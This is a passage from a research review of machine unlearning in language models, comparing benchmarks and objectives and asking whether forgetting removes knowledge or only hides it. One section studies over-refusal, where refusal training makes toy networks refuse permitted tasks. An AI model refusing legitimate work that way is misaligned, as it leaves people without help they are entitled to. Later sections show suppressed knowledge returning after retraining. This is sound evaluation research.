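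Ordinary documents overlap in the facts they contain. For example, a news report that a publisher wants removed may describe an earthquake that Wikipedia also covers, and the model should forget the report but keep the shared facts. Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2025) built the DUSK benchmark to test this. They had GPT-4 invent 120 professors and wrote about them in five documents, each in a different style. Sixty of the professors appear in all five documents, and each document also has 12 professors of its own. The model must forget one document, including the 12 professors found only there, but keep what it knows about the 60 shared ones.

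The model was Llama-3-8B, and the scores for the first three kinds of knowledge measure word overlap with the correct answers.

| Method | Facts only in the forgotten document | Shared facts | Facts only in retained documents | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 83.8 | 98.6 | 88.7 | 40.3 |
| Retrained | 5.2 | 98.3 | 84.8 | 40.6 |
| Gradient ascent | 24.3 | 50.7 | 52.5 | 37.5 |
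| Gradient ascent, retain-set training | 38.2 | 63.7 | 63.6 | 39.0 |
| Gradient ascent, KL term | 24.9 | 56.2 | 57.4 | 38.6 |
| NPO | 43.0 | 73.4 | 69.6 | 39.5 |
| NPO, retain-set training | 27.1 | 54.4 | 51.1 | 37.8 |
| NPO, KL term | 30.4 | 52.7 | 52.8 | 37.7 |

Every method badly damaged the model's knowledge of the shared facts, even though four retained documents still supported them. Most methods left the model further below the retrained model on these facts than on facts found only in retained documents. The average score on six general tests hardly changed, so a developer who checked only those tests would have missed most of the damage.

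The rows need careful comparison because Jeung and colleagues stopped each run at the first epoch in which the score on facts from retained documents fell below 70, and some runs had dropped far below that by then. NPO scores worse with a retain term, but the versions with one had also forgotten much more when they stopped. The fairest comparison is between gradient ascent with and without the KL term, since both scored about 24 or 25 on the forgotten facts. There the KL term preserved about five points on each kind of knowledge the model should have kept, which is small next to the 40-point loss that remained on the shared facts.

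A user's question can also contain both kinds of content. Hu, Kale and colleagues (2025) test this in the BLUR benchmark by joining a forget question to a retain question in one prompt. In one example, the forget question is what Harry Potter sees in the Mirror of Erised, and the retain question is about the name of a kingdom in a different fantasy series. A good unlearned model should still answer the retain question. The table shows how much of the original model's answer to that question remains, on a scale from 0 to 1.

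| Method | Harry Potter, retain question alone | Harry Potter, both questions | RWKU, retain question alone | RWKU, both questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.31 | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| Gradient ascent, KL term | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.09 |
| NPO | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.05 |
| NPO, KL term | 0.30 | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.06 |

Adding a forget question cut the scores by a factor of two to more than three, and the KL term made almost no difference. Part of the drop may come from asking two questions at once. This can't be ruled out because the main results don't include a matching score for the original model before unlearning. The drop is still consistent with the limits of a KL term, since none of the retain prompts combined the two subjects.

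A different kind of overlap did less damage. Hu and colleagues replaced one wrong option in MMLU questions with a term from the hazardous WMDP material. Models trained with gradient ascent or NPO changed in accuracy by less than one percentage point, perhaps because training had already made them unlikely to produce such terms. A model trained with RMU, which scrambles internal activations, fell from 61 to 50 per cent accuracy.

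### Choosing what to forget

People who ask a company to stop its model from reproducing a song do not supply a forget set. *What to Forget in Unlearning?* (Jha, Allouah and colleagues, August 2026) studies how to turn such a request into training data. Its benchmark, CleanSlate, covers 4,616 songs from the American charts and 50 books. The lyrics of "Never Gonna Give You Up" match passages in at least 147 documents in one training corpus, and the sources found for the song include a Python file and a sandwich review. A recent song by The Weeknd overlaps with a corpus that predates it because the lyrics quote a poem from 1910.

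In each test, the model must forget 50 works. The main measure counts 100-character passages that the model would continue word for word with a probability of at least 0.001. Unlearning should lower this count for the requested works and leave it unchanged for all others. The researchers built some forget sets by searching training corpora for related text and, as a stress test, built others from the requested works themselves. The next table averages the results over three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. UNDIAL trains the model on its own predictions after lowering the refused token's logit.

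| Source of the forget set | Method | Reduction, requested works (%) | Reduction, other works (%) | Change on general tests (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword search | SimNPO | 10.5 | 18.7 | −0.2 |
| Keyword search | UNDIAL | 98.2 | 83.5 | −1.3 |
| Keyword search | RMU | 32.8 | 35.5 | −12.7 |
| The works themselves | SimNPO | 100.0 | 84.9 | −5.1 |
| The works themselves | UNDIAL | 100.0 | 84.1 | +0.1 |
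| The works themselves | RMU | 67.5 | 66.1 | −5.9 |

The same forget sets produced almost no forgetting with SimNPO and almost complete forgetting with UNDIAL, so the data and the loss have to be judged together. Every method that strongly suppressed the target works also suppressed most of the works it was not meant to remove. Having the exact text did not help. Jha and colleagues suggest that this happens because works share supporting text in the training corpus. The training may also discourage the model from continuing memorised text of any kind, which would explain how UNDIAL could suppress so many songs and books without lowering the general test scores.

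### Penalising only the unwanted words

Even a well-chosen forget set contains many harmless words, but penalising only the unwanted ones gave NPO limited protection in the earlier test by Zhou and colleagues. Yüce, Nikolaou and Flammarion (2026), in *Learning What to Forget*, offer a way to define which words are safe to penalise. For each token i in the forget set, they define the retain conflict as

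κᵢ = minimum over θ of [ (retain loss − its lowest possible value) + (forget loss on token i − its lowest possible value) ]

A name or date should have low conflict, since some model could predict all the retained text well and still give that token a low probability. A word like "the" has high conflict, because a model that couldn't produce it would also predict retained text badly. Computing κ directly would require optimising a separate model for every token, so the practical method, ATWU, trains a small linear scorer on the model's internal representations. It alternates between updating the scorer and the model, with a penalty that keeps the share of selected tokens near a chosen target.

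The forget loss is p^β × log p, as in weighted gradient ascent, but here the gradient also passes through the weight p^β. The loss is lowest at p = e^(−1/β), about 0.37 for β = 1, so gradient descent raises the probability p when it is below that value.

The most useful experiment for the dispute varied the loss and the choice of tokens separately. Every run used a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on TOFU's 20-author task and included training on the retain set. The score is the percentage of forget-set knowledge removed minus the percentage of retained knowledge lost. Removal is measured with whichever of several phrasings reveals the most remaining knowledge.

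| Tokens penalised | Gradient ascent | Bounded loss |
|---|---|---|
| All, with equal weights | not tested | 41.5 |
| Chosen by the learned scorer | 27.2 | 58.5 |
| Chosen by correct labels | 39.5 | 86.2 |

Gradient ascent with correct labels scored lower than the bounded loss with no labels. It lost only 7.9 per cent of the knowledge it should have kept, but its score was low because it removed just 47 per cent of the knowledge it should have forgotten, presumably because stronger training would have done too much harm. The bounded loss with correct labels removed 90 per cent and lost 3.9 per cent. A version of ATWU that also includes the token's score in the exponent reached 78.1 without labels.

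Yüce and colleagues conclude that accurate token selection cannot make up for a poor loss. Their table supports this but also shows that knowing the right tokens more than doubled the score of a good loss. Each result comes from a single run judged by a language model. The division between safe and unsafe tokens may also be less clean outside TOFU, because each invented fact in TOFU is usually contained in a few words.

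### Damage to refusals learned earlier

A retain set can easily leave out the refusal behaviour a model learned in safety training. *Revocable Learned State via Process Sidecars* (Sweeney, 2026) tested the effect of removing knowledge that a model learned before its safety training. Small language models first memorised secret codes linked to invented projects and then learned to refuse questions about those projects. A comparison model received the same safety training but never saw the codes. After gradient ascent on the codes, the models' preference for refusing was far below the comparison model's in every configuration tested.

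A standard approximation explains the direction of the effect. If one unlearning step moves the parameters by αd, the loss on the safety data changes by about

α × (∇L_safety · d) + (α²/2) × dᵀ∇²L_safety d

Safety training has already brought L_safety close to a minimum, so the gradient is small and the first term is close to zero. Near a minimum, the loss curves upward in most directions, so the second term is usually positive. The second term grows with the square of the distance, so ten equal steps in the same direction raise the safety loss about a hundred times as much as one step.

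Sweeney proposes subtracting the parameter changes that stored the codes, along with an estimate of how the later safety training altered their effect. In all 60 trials of the main experiment, this preserved refusals better than subtracting the original changes alone. It requires one more run of the safety training and saved copies of the earlier models, which a developer starting from someone else's model won't have. The gradient ascent experiments covered models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters, and the approximation does not predict how large the damage will be. Including refusals in the retain set is still a sensible precaution.

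### Pretraining order and over-refusal

Refusal training can also make a model refuse tasks it should still perform, which researchers call over-refusal. A toy study suggests that this depends partly on the order in which the model first learned the tasks. In *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (July 2026), Bruijns, Rubruck and colleagues trained tiny transformers, with two layers and four attention heads per layer, to copy either the first or the last symbol of a five-symbol string. Each prompt gave four solved examples, from which the transformer had to infer which task to perform on a fifth string.

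The team trained 100 networks in each of two ways, using 20,000 such prompts and different random seeds. Balanced training used equal numbers of prompts from both tasks throughout. Imbalanced training began with 90 per cent of one task and moved gradually to an equal mix. All 100 imbalanced networks learned both tasks, but only 22 of the balanced ones reached 90 per cent accuracy on new prompts. The refusal experiment used only those 22.

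The researchers then trained the networks to give a refusal symbol for one task, with the permitted task making up 10 per cent of the fine-tuning data. Networks from balanced training often refused the permitted task too, especially early in fine-tuning, while networks from imbalanced training rarely did. The result was the same whichever task the networks had to refuse.

The difference seems to come from how the networks organised the two tasks. When the researchers replaced the output of the second attention layer with its average, the balanced networks scored only 52 and 43 per cent on the two tasks. The imbalanced networks scored 2 per cent on copying the first symbol but still 99 per cent on copying the last. The balanced networks therefore ran both tasks through the same component, and refusal training modified that component even though the permitted task also needed it.

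Bruijns and colleagues found similar results with four-layer networks. In a second experiment, with an artificial language, early training on rule-following sentences made the networks follow the rules more reliably. Nobody has shown the effect in a large language model, where thousands of skills develop together and no single skill makes up 90 per cent of the data at the start. Even if the effect does occur there, it can help only developers who control pretraining, because fine-tuning can't change the order in which a finished model learned its skills.

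## How the objectives compare when tested side by side

An objective may do well in the paper that introduced it because the forget set was easy, the retain set was helpful or the tuning was careful. To find out which objective makes a model forget the most with the least loss of ability, researchers have to test several on the same model and data. In 2025 and 2026 they ran such tests using invented authors, outdated programming functions, facts about real people and places, and questions in five languages.

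### OpenUnlearning and its test of the measures

In 2025 Dorna and colleagues released OpenUnlearning, a shared code library for unlearning experiments. Until then most teams had tested methods in their own code, and the same method name could refer to different formulas. NPO, for instance, had different formulas for the TOFU and MUSE benchmarks.

Before ranking any methods, the team checked whether the usual measures of forgetting can detect knowledge. They trained 30 versions of Llama 3.2 1B on facts about 20 of TOFU's invented authors, presented as questions and answers, paraphrases or biographies, and another 30 on similar material without those facts. A faithful measure should give higher scores to the models trained on the facts. Its AUC is 1 if every one of them scores higher than every model in the other group.

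The truth ratio scored 0.95. Word overlap with the true answer, which many papers rely on, scored 0.79, and the probability of a paraphrased answer scored 0.71. Word overlap is misleading because a model can match the parts of an answer that contain no facts.

Dorna and colleagues also checked whether a good forgetting score survived a relearning test and the rounding of the model's weights to four-bit precision. Extraction strength did best overall:

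extraction strength = 1 − k / |y|

where |y| is the answer's length in tokens and k is the smallest number of opening tokens that someone must supply before the model completes the rest exactly. This measure catches the 20-token answer whose first token alone has become unlikely. Once a user supplies that token, the model finishes the answer, so the extraction strength is 0.95. Membership inference attacks separated the two groups of models well, with AUCs of 0.81 to 0.93, but their verdicts often changed after rounding. That is a problem for any privacy claim that depends on them.

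### One set of models, two rankings

The comparison covered eight methods on TOFU's 20-author task: gradient difference, supervised refusal training, DPO with "I don't know", AltPO, NPO, SimNPO, RMU and UNDIAL. All eight used the same 1-billion-parameter model and included some protection for retained data.

Each unlearned model received three scores between 0 and 1. The forgetting score combined extraction strength with three other measures of remaining knowledge. The privacy score compared membership inference attack results for the unlearned model and a retrained model. The utility score combined TOFU's utility measure with a check for gibberish in answers about the forgotten authors.

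The paper allots 27 tuning trials to each method, although the settings it lists come to 20 for gradient difference and refusal training, 24 for SimNPO and 27 for the rest. For each method, the team picked the setting with the best harmonic mean of forgetting and utility. They left privacy out of this choice because a developer would not have a retrained model to compare with. They then ranked the chosen models with and without the privacy score.

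| Method | Privacy score | Combined score with privacy | Combined score without privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimNPO | 0.63 | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| RMU | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| UNDIAL | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| AltPO | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.76 |
| Refusal training | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| NPO | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.69 |
| DPO with a refusal | 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.71 |
| Gradient difference | 0.003 | 0.009 | 0.87 |

The same gradient difference model is last in one ranking and first in the other. Its forgetting score was 0.97, while a model retrained without the data about the authors scores only 0.31, because even that model predicts some of the words correctly. By the formula without privacy, the retrained model would score about 0.47, below six of the eight methods. Since the retrained model is the ideal outcome, that ranking mostly rewards excessive forgetting.

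The ranking with privacy is also flawed, because the tuning favored as much forgetting as utility allowed, while the final score penalized models for forgetting more than a retrained model would. NPO, DPO and AltPO all had settings that forgot a lot with little loss of utility, so the tuning selected those settings, and their poor privacy scores then lowered their final rank. SimNPO's best setting reached only 0.49 on the tuning score, and it ended near the retrained model at least partly because no stronger setting in its range was worth choosing. A gentler NPO run might have done as well. Dorna and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of ranking matters this much and leave open which one to use.

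### Outdated functions in code models

Software libraries retire functions, but models that learned from old code keep suggesting them. In *What Was Once Learned May Need to Be Unlearned*, Liu, He and colleagues (2026) tested eight unlearning methods on three code models, using about 80 retired functions from Python libraries. They kept a prompt only if the original model had suggested the retired function in at least one of five attempts. They trained on half the prompts and tested on the other half, and the forgetting carried over almost completely to the new code.

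On Qwen2.5-Coder, a 3-billion-parameter model, gradient difference cut the share of completions containing a retired function from 33.5 to 5.4 per cent. The model's score on HumanEval, a test of writing working programs, barely changed. NPO cut the share to 13.1 per cent and SimNPO to 1.6 per cent, but SimNPO also lowered the HumanEval score from 51.8 to 41.5. The paper concludes that gradient difference offers the best balance.

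Gradient difference's win is surprising because its forget loss is unbounded, but the set-up explains much of it. By the paper's description, only gradient difference and a variant with a KL term trained on retained data. Those data were also unusually well matched to the forget data, because the team paired each forget prompt with the model's own most frequent acceptable completion of it. Gradient difference therefore had a plausible alternative answer to learn, much as AltPO does, while NPO and SimNPO had none.

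The team also put NPO and DPO at a disadvantage by giving both a β of 1, using settings from earlier papers. At that value, as the 20-token example showed, NPO nearly stops changing the model while it can still produce much of the refused text. The formula therefore predicts weak forgetting at this β, and the result is little evidence of how NPO performs with a β of 0.1.

Which objective does better also depends on the model and the material. On the other two models, NPO changed unrelated code less than gradient difference did but left far more retired functions in place. On new prompts for the SciPy library, Qwen2.5-Coder still suggested retired functions in 21.2 per cent of completions after gradient difference and 23.2 per cent after NPO. For TensorFlow, the figures were 2.4 and 5.8 per cent. Functions retired after a model's training data ended were also harder to remove. With gradient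 difference, the remaining share on StarCoder2 was 16.0 per cent for these functions, of which there were only three, and 3.5 per cent for the rest.

The team also tested a model-editing method that trains the model to use each function's official replacement. Qwen2.5-Coder then used the replacement in 88 per cent of completions, but its HumanEval score dropped to 4.3. Training a model to give a fixed replacement can apparently do as much harm in code as training it to give a fixed refusal does in conversation.

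### Facts about real people and places

In *Does Forgetting Transfer Across Modalities?*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared gradient ascent, NPO, supervised refusal training and a form of DPO that trains a model to prefer a false statement to the true one. They used models that read both text and images, and first checked that the models recognised each of the 250 targets, which included people, landmarks and films, by name and by picture. The training data covered only these targets, so no objective had a retain set to preserve the models' other knowledge.

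When Qwen3-VL-8B was trained and questioned using only text, NPO removed the most, lowering accuracy on the targets from 85.1 to 49.8 per cent. DPO preserved the most, with accuracy on related facts falling from 82.3 to 71.6 per cent. Refusal training came between the two on both measures. For each point of retained accuracy lost, NPO and DPO each removed about 2.4 points of target accuracy, refusal training 2.6 and gradient ascent 1.6. The first three objectives therefore removed target knowledge at roughly the same rate relative to the related knowledge lost, and gradient ascent was plainly worse. The order was the same on a 32-billion-parameter model.

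None of the objectives came close to complete forgetting. In the best result, the model still answered half the direct questions correctly, and the NPO model trained on text answered 71 per cent correctly when a photograph replaced the name.

### Forgetting across five languages

*Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2026) translated TOFU into Chinese, German, Russian and Turkish. Its main experiments used DPO, with refusals drawn from a pool of 100 phrasings, to make models forget two authors. When Qwen2.5-7B had both learned and unlearned the authors in English, its score on English questions fell from 93 to 3.

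The language of the forget set made a large difference. A model that had learned the authors in Turkish lost 55 of its 99 points on Turkish questions after unlearning in English. In the opposite case, a model that had learned them in English lost only 16 of its 93 points after unlearning in Turkish. Gradient ascent and NPO gave the same general pattern, so the study gives no reason to prefer either one. A ranking based on English questions therefore doesn't measure what each model would still reveal in another language.

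DPO with a refusal as the preferred answer had severely degraded models in earlier tests on TOFU, but in this test it barely affected answers about the retained authors. This test used a small forget set and a low learning rate, and paired each forget example with ten retained examples and a KL term.

### Baselines in a paper that proposes a new method

Researchers who propose a new method also test older ones as baselines, and they have good reason to tune their own method more carefully. Comparisons between the baselines are less prone to this bias. *Spectral Unlearning* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) proposes a new way of updating the model's weight matrices and reports results for gradient difference, NPO and RMU with both this method and the standard AdamW optimiser. Its combined score covers forgetting, privacy and utility, as OpenUnlearning's does, but on a different scale.

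| Model and task | Gradient difference | NPO | RMU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, 20 authors | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, 10 authors | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.65 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, 20 authors | 0.38 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, 10 authors | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.72 |

NPO matches or beats RMU when the model has to forget 20 authors, but falls well behind when it has to forget 10. In the 10-author test, NPO also falls slightly below gradient difference on the smaller model. Forgetting fewer authors should be easier, so the difference is more likely due to training settings that suited one task better than the other.

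The optimiser mattered about as much as the objective. Switching from AdamW to Sophia, another existing optimiser, raised NPO's score from 0.54 to 0.66 on the 10-author task with the smaller model. The best version of the new method reached 0.67, so changing the optimiser gave NPO nearly the same improvement.

### The results in one table

The next table combines the five studies, but the numbers are comparable only within each study. For the TOFU scores between 0 and 1, higher means more forgetting or more ability. An arrow separates the percentage or score before unlearning from the one after. Retained ability is measured by HumanEval for the code model and by accuracy on related facts for the image model. The image model's results here are for text-only training and questions. "Unclear" means we can't tell from the scores what the model wrote.

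| Study and model | Objective | Forgetting | Retained ability | Form of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dorna and colleagues, Llama 3.2 1B | Gradient difference | 0.97 | 0.79 | unclear |
| | AltPO | 0.63 | 0.95 | mostly fluent |
| | DPO with a refusal | 0.56 | 0.95 | mostly fluent |
| | NPO | 0.52 | 0.99 | fluent |
| | SimNPO | 0.32 | 1.00 | fluent |
| | Refusal training | 0.08 | 0.93 | mostly fluent |
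| | Retrained model | 0.31 | 0.99 | fluent |
| Choi and colleagues, Llama 3.2 1B, 20 authors | Gradient difference | 0.56 | 0.45 | unclear |
| | NPO | 0.66 | 0.59 | unclear |
| | Retrained model | 0.65 | 0.61 | unclear |
| Liu and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Coder 3B | Gradient ascent | 33.5 → 2.1 | 51.8 → 42.7 | unclear |
| | Gradient difference | 33.5 → 5.4 | 51.8 → 51.2 | other code |
| | DPO with a refusal | 33.5 → 10.7 | 51.8 → 47.0 | unclear |
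| | NPO | 33.5 → 13.1 | 51.8 → 53.1 | other code |
| | SimNPO | 33.5 → 1.6 | 51.8 → 41.5 | unclear |
| | Random labels | 33.5 → 0.03 | 51.8 → 0.6 | mostly empty |
| Liu and colleagues, Qwen3-VL-8B | Gradient ascent | 85.1 → 55.1 | 82.3 → 63.2 | refusal |
| | DPO with a false answer | 85.1 → 58.9 | 82.3 → 71.6 | refusal |
| | NPO | 85.1 → 49.8 | 82.3 → 67.4 | refusal |
| | Refusal training | 85.1 → 52.9 | 82.3 → 70.1 | refusal |
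| Xiang and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B, English | DPO with a refusal | 93 → 3 | very small changes | refusal |

There is little evidence on the form of the models' output. OpenUnlearning's utility score penalises gibberish but does not distinguish refusals from wrong answers. The entries for the code and image models each come from a single published example.

In the image example, the researchers asked for Taylor Swift's place of birth. After they fine-tuned all the weights on text, the model gave some version of "I do not know" under every objective, even the DPO variant that had trained on false statements. When they trained only small LoRA add-on matrices, the model gave wrong or vague places such as "Lancaster", "South America" and "USA" under gradient ascent, DPO and NPO. The answer a model gives in place of the refused content may therefore depend on how much training has changed the model,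 as well as on the objective.

### Why the rankings change

Much of the disagreement comes from how aggressively each team trained. In the image study, NPO forgets more than DPO whenever the two train in the same way. But DPO with all the weights trainable left target accuracy at 58.9 per cent, lower than the 62.0 per cent left by NPO with LoRA, so comparing only those two runs would wrongly suggest that DPO forgets more.

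The code study ran every objective for five epochs, but equal training time doesn't make the comparison fair, because gradient ascent keeps changing the model throughout the run, while NPO with a large β does almost all of its unlearning early. A better comparison would train models with each objective at several strengths and measure how much they forget at the same level of retained ability. Dorna and colleagues have published more than 450 trained models that could be used for this comparison.

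Methods with the same name also differ between studies. "DPO" trains the model to prefer a refusal in the code and language studies, but a false statement in the image study. Xiang and colleagues changed NPO by using the model from before it learned about the invented authors as the frozen reference. The log-ratio therefore starts above zero and reaches zero when the answer is as unlikely as it was before the model learned it. This gives training a sensible point of reference, which ordinary NPO lacks. It works on TOFU because the researchers taught the model the facts themselves, but no such earlier model exists for knowledge from pretraining.

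Rewording the test questions seems to affect accuracy more than it affects the ranking of the objectives. In the image study's text-only results, accuracy after NPO was 49.8 per cent on the direct questions, 55.6 per cent on reworded ones and 53.1 per cent on questions that required two linked facts. The other objectives also removed less when the wording changed. NPO still removed the most on both reworded and two-step questions, followed by refusal training, gradient ascent and DPO.

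Prompts that mix a forget question with a retain question, as in the BLUR benchmark, are a harder test. An objective that teaches the model to refuse whenever a topic appears could do especially badly on them, but none of the five comparisons in the table includes such prompts.

### Do the benchmarks overstate progress?

Thaker, Hu and colleagues call the benchmarks "weak measures of progress" in a position paper. One concern is that the original TOFU tests reuse the training questions, so a model can pass by learning to avoid particular wordings. Dorna and colleagues cite work by Doshi and Stickland in which simple rewording raised the scores of supposedly unlearned models as much as tenfold. A broader complaint is that the division into a forget set and a retain set is unrealistic, since real requests do not come with the data already divided this way.

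Benchmark designers have addressed some of these criticisms. OpenUnlearning tests with paraphrased questions and has checked its measures against models whose knowledge is certain. The code benchmark uses prompts that were absent from training and discards those where the model never showed the unwanted behaviour. The image benchmark drops subjects that the models did not recognise, because unlearning would appear to have worked on a model that knew little to begin with. These changes improve the tests, and the results got worse, as the critics would expect. In the image study, models still answered half the direct questions after the strongest training.

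The replies do not address the complaint about the forget and retain sets, which Dorna and colleagues accept. They say that this arrangement needs more scrutiny and that the field needs more realistic tests. The criticism seems right about how much progress has been made. It is less damaging to comparisons between objectives, because a benchmark that is too easy for every method can still show that one does more harm than another. This holds at least where the objectives keep the same ranking after rewording, as they did in the image study.

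### The missing classification objectives

These comparisons include no results for binary classification objectives such as BCO, KTO, the unlikelihood and Cringe losses, DIRECTOR, FLAT and Temper-Then-Tilt. Despite its name, random-label training is not a binary classification objective, because it does not teach a model to tell acceptable text from refused text.

The closest substitute for BCO is NPO with a retain term, which can start out exactly as BCO does. Its results on TOFU are respectable, but they cannot show whether it would help to shift weight towards damaged acceptable text later in training, as BCO does. The code benchmark would be a good place to test this because it already has a refused and an acceptable completion for each training prompt, the labels that BCO and KTO need. It also has a strong gradient difference result to use as a baseline.

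## Whether the content leaves the model or is only suppressed

The side-by-side comparisons grade the answers a model gives, but a model can stop giving an answer while its weights still hold the information. When an objective such as gradient ascent or NPO does well on a benchmark, researchers disagree about whether it has removed the information or only suppressed it.

There is some reason to hope that fine-tuning can remove content rather than only suppress it. *SoK* (2025), a survey, classifies gradient ascent and its variants as "removal-intended" methods. *Provable Unlearning with Gradient Ascent on Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) proves that one ascent step of the right size unlearns successfully in linear models and small two-layer networks. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) claims "almost irreversible" forgetting in its title.

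Sceptics think that losses on the model's output mostly suppress knowledge rather than remove it. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* warns that gradient ascent and NPO may redistribute knowledge even when they succeed on standard measures. Rathi and Radford (2026) argue in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* that a capability is extremely hard to remove once a base model has it, and that developers should keep the relevant text out of pretraining.

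The proof offers limited support for the view that fine-tuning can remove content. It requires a carefully chosen step size, but the missing-targets problem leaves the right size unknown. Like the theorem on NPO's slower drift, it also assumes that training examples are nearly orthogonal, which texts with shared words and grammar are not. Experiments have to settle the dispute, either by retraining the unlearned model or by examining its internals.

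### Retraining on separate facts

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, give removal an exact definition. Take a question with two plausible answers, such as whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. Let Y be the true answer, θ the trained weights and U(θ) the weights after unlearning. The information has left the model only if

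I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where I is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. If the true year had been 1949 instead of 1948, the unlearned weights should not differ in any predictable way.

Nobody can compute whether a real model still contains the removed content, so researchers estimate it with relearning tests. The simplest version fine-tunes the unlearned model on the material it was meant to forget and records how quickly its performance returns. Deeb and Roger object that there is no baseline to compare this speed against. A model might recover a fact in 50 steps because it had kept the fact, or because 50 steps are enough to teach it from scratch. A method designed to slow fine-tuning could also pass the test without removing anything.

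Their version splits the forgotten facts into two groups that share as little information as possible, retrains the model on one group, and tests it on the other. The date of one event doesn't reveal the date of another, so accuracy above chance must come from information still in the weights.

One study applied gradient difference, RMU and training on wrong answers to Llama 3 8B. To test knowledge from pretraining, it used dates of twentieth-century events, categories of MMLU questions and a version of WMDP with less overlap between questions. Each test retrained the model on 628 facts and measured its accuracy on another 157. Among runs where unlearning lowered accuracy on retained knowledge by at most 5 per cent, the model recovered at least 88 per cent of the accuracy that the original model reached after the same retraining, whichever method was used.

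That percentage includes lucky guesses. If the original model scores 65 per cent on four-choice questions, an 88 per cent recovery means a score of 57 per cent, and a model that knew nothing would still "recover" 38 per cent. If we count only the score above the 25 per cent expected from guessing, about four-fifths of the knowledge would have returned, so the conclusion still holds.

Deeb and Roger also tested invented birthdays that they had first taught the model by fine-tuning. Their results suggest that unlearning looks more robust on such facts than on knowledge from pretraining. This is a reason to be careful with results from TOFU, which also adds its facts by fine-tuning.

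### How deep the forgetting goes

Activation patching tests whether another model can recover the forgotten answer from the unlearned model's internal activations. Unlike relearning tests, it does not change the unlearned model. *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (Lee, Kim and Jo, 2026) turns this test into a score.

They use a full model that knows the forgotten authors, a retrained model that never saw them, and the unlearned model. All three read the same question and answer. At one layer at a time, the researchers replace the full model's activations with those of the retrained model, and record the average fall in the log-probability of the answer's key words. Call this fall D_ret. They repeat the step with activations from the unlearned model to get D_unl. The erasure at that layer is

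e = D_unl / D_ret, limited to the range from 0 to 1

and the depth score is the average of e over layers, weighted by D_ret:

depth = sum over layers of (D_ret × e) / sum over layers of D_ret

Layers where D_ret is 0.05 or less are excluded because they hold almost nothing specific to the forgotten authors. Suppose two layers have D_ret values of 0.5 and 1.5, and D_unl values of 0.1 and 1.2. Their erasures are 0.2 and 0.8, and the depth is 1.3 / 2.0, or 0.65. A depth of 0 means the full model can still recover the answer from the unlearned model's activations, and a depth of 1 means it can recover no more than it could from the retrained model's.

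In OpenUnlearning's test of whether a measure can detect knowledge, the score had an AUC of 0.971, slightly above the truth ratio's. A depth of 0.77 best separated models with the facts from models without them. In a further check, a model trained on half of the forgotten authors scored about 0.5.

Lee and colleagues scored 150 unlearned models, made by applying eight methods to a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on TOFU's 20-author task. The table gives the depth for each method's best setting, chosen without looking at depth. The last column shows how closely the unlearned model matched the retrained one under membership inference attacks, where 1 is a perfect match.

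| Method | Depth | Match under membership inference |
|---|---|---|
| UNDIAL | 0.87 | 0.09 |
| AltPO | 0.82 | 0.95 |
| SimNPO | 0.74 | 0.82 |
| DPO with a refusal | 0.69 | 0.76 |
| RMU | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| NPO | 0.62 | 0.88 |
| Gradient difference | 0.52 | 0.79 |
| Supervised refusal training | 0.25 | 0.00 |

Only UNDIAL and AltPO have depth scores above 0.77. The score is capped at 1, so it can't distinguish correct removal from excessive removal. UNDIAL's poor match to the retrained model shows why depth should be paired with another measure. AltPO's result is the best evidence here that a loss on the output can remove content deep inside the model. The ranking of the other methods is less certain. When Lee and colleagues included depth in the criteria for choosing settings, they selected a higher learning rate for NPO, and its depth score rose by 0.20 to match AltPO's. They did not test a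 binary classification objective.

Supervised refusal training did badly. In one model trained this way, yes-or-no questions had a depth of 0.62, but names, book titles and every other kind of answer stayed below 0.05. Lee and colleagues suggest that "I don't know" partly negates a "yes" but is unrelated in meaning to a person's name, so training changes only the output.

DPO can similarly leave some of the content in the model. For one question whose answer was "historical fiction", a simpler test that decodes the middle layers directly through the output layer measured erasure at 0.80, while patching measured it at 0.21. The middle layers still held the information in a form that the model's later layers could decode but the output layer alone could not.

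These results come from one small model and from facts taught by fine-tuning, and unlearning tends to look more robust on such facts. The exact score also requires a retrained model, though a version without one ranks the 150 models in almost the same order. Depth doesn't predict relearning in any simple way. Lee and colleagues count it as a strength that the score hardly changes after one round of retraining on the forgotten material, but the model can quickly regain the answers.

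### Neurons that hide the answer

Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Erase or Hide?*, looked for the mechanism of hiding. They estimate how much a neuron contributes to an answer y by multiplying its activation h by the gradient of the answer's probability:

A = h × ∂p(y | x)/∂h

A neuron supports the answer if its A is positive and opposes it if its A is negative. Suppose, for simplicity, that the contributions to an answer are +5 and −1. Unlearning could reduce the +5 to +1, or leave the +5 alone and strengthen the −1 to −5. The total is zero either way, but in the second case the support for the answer is intact, and any later training that disturbs the opposing neurons can bring the answer back.

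They tested gradient ascent, gradient difference, DPO, NPO and RMU on facts about celebrities. The second pattern dominated in most of the models, with opposing contributions growing more than supporting ones shrank. They call the neurons that take on this opposing role "spurious unlearning neurons". Under gradient difference, these neurons appeared mainly in the parts of the attention layers that determine which earlier words the model draws on, and support for the answer fell only in the last layers.

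The gradient is a local estimate and can't prove what a neuron would do if training changed it, so the team also ran relearning tests. They retrained each model on either 10 per cent of the forget set or 1,000 unrelated ordinary instructions, then tested it on the remaining forgotten facts. The table gives the percentage answered correctly after retraining. Every score starts at zero because the test includes only questions the unlearned model had answered wrongly.

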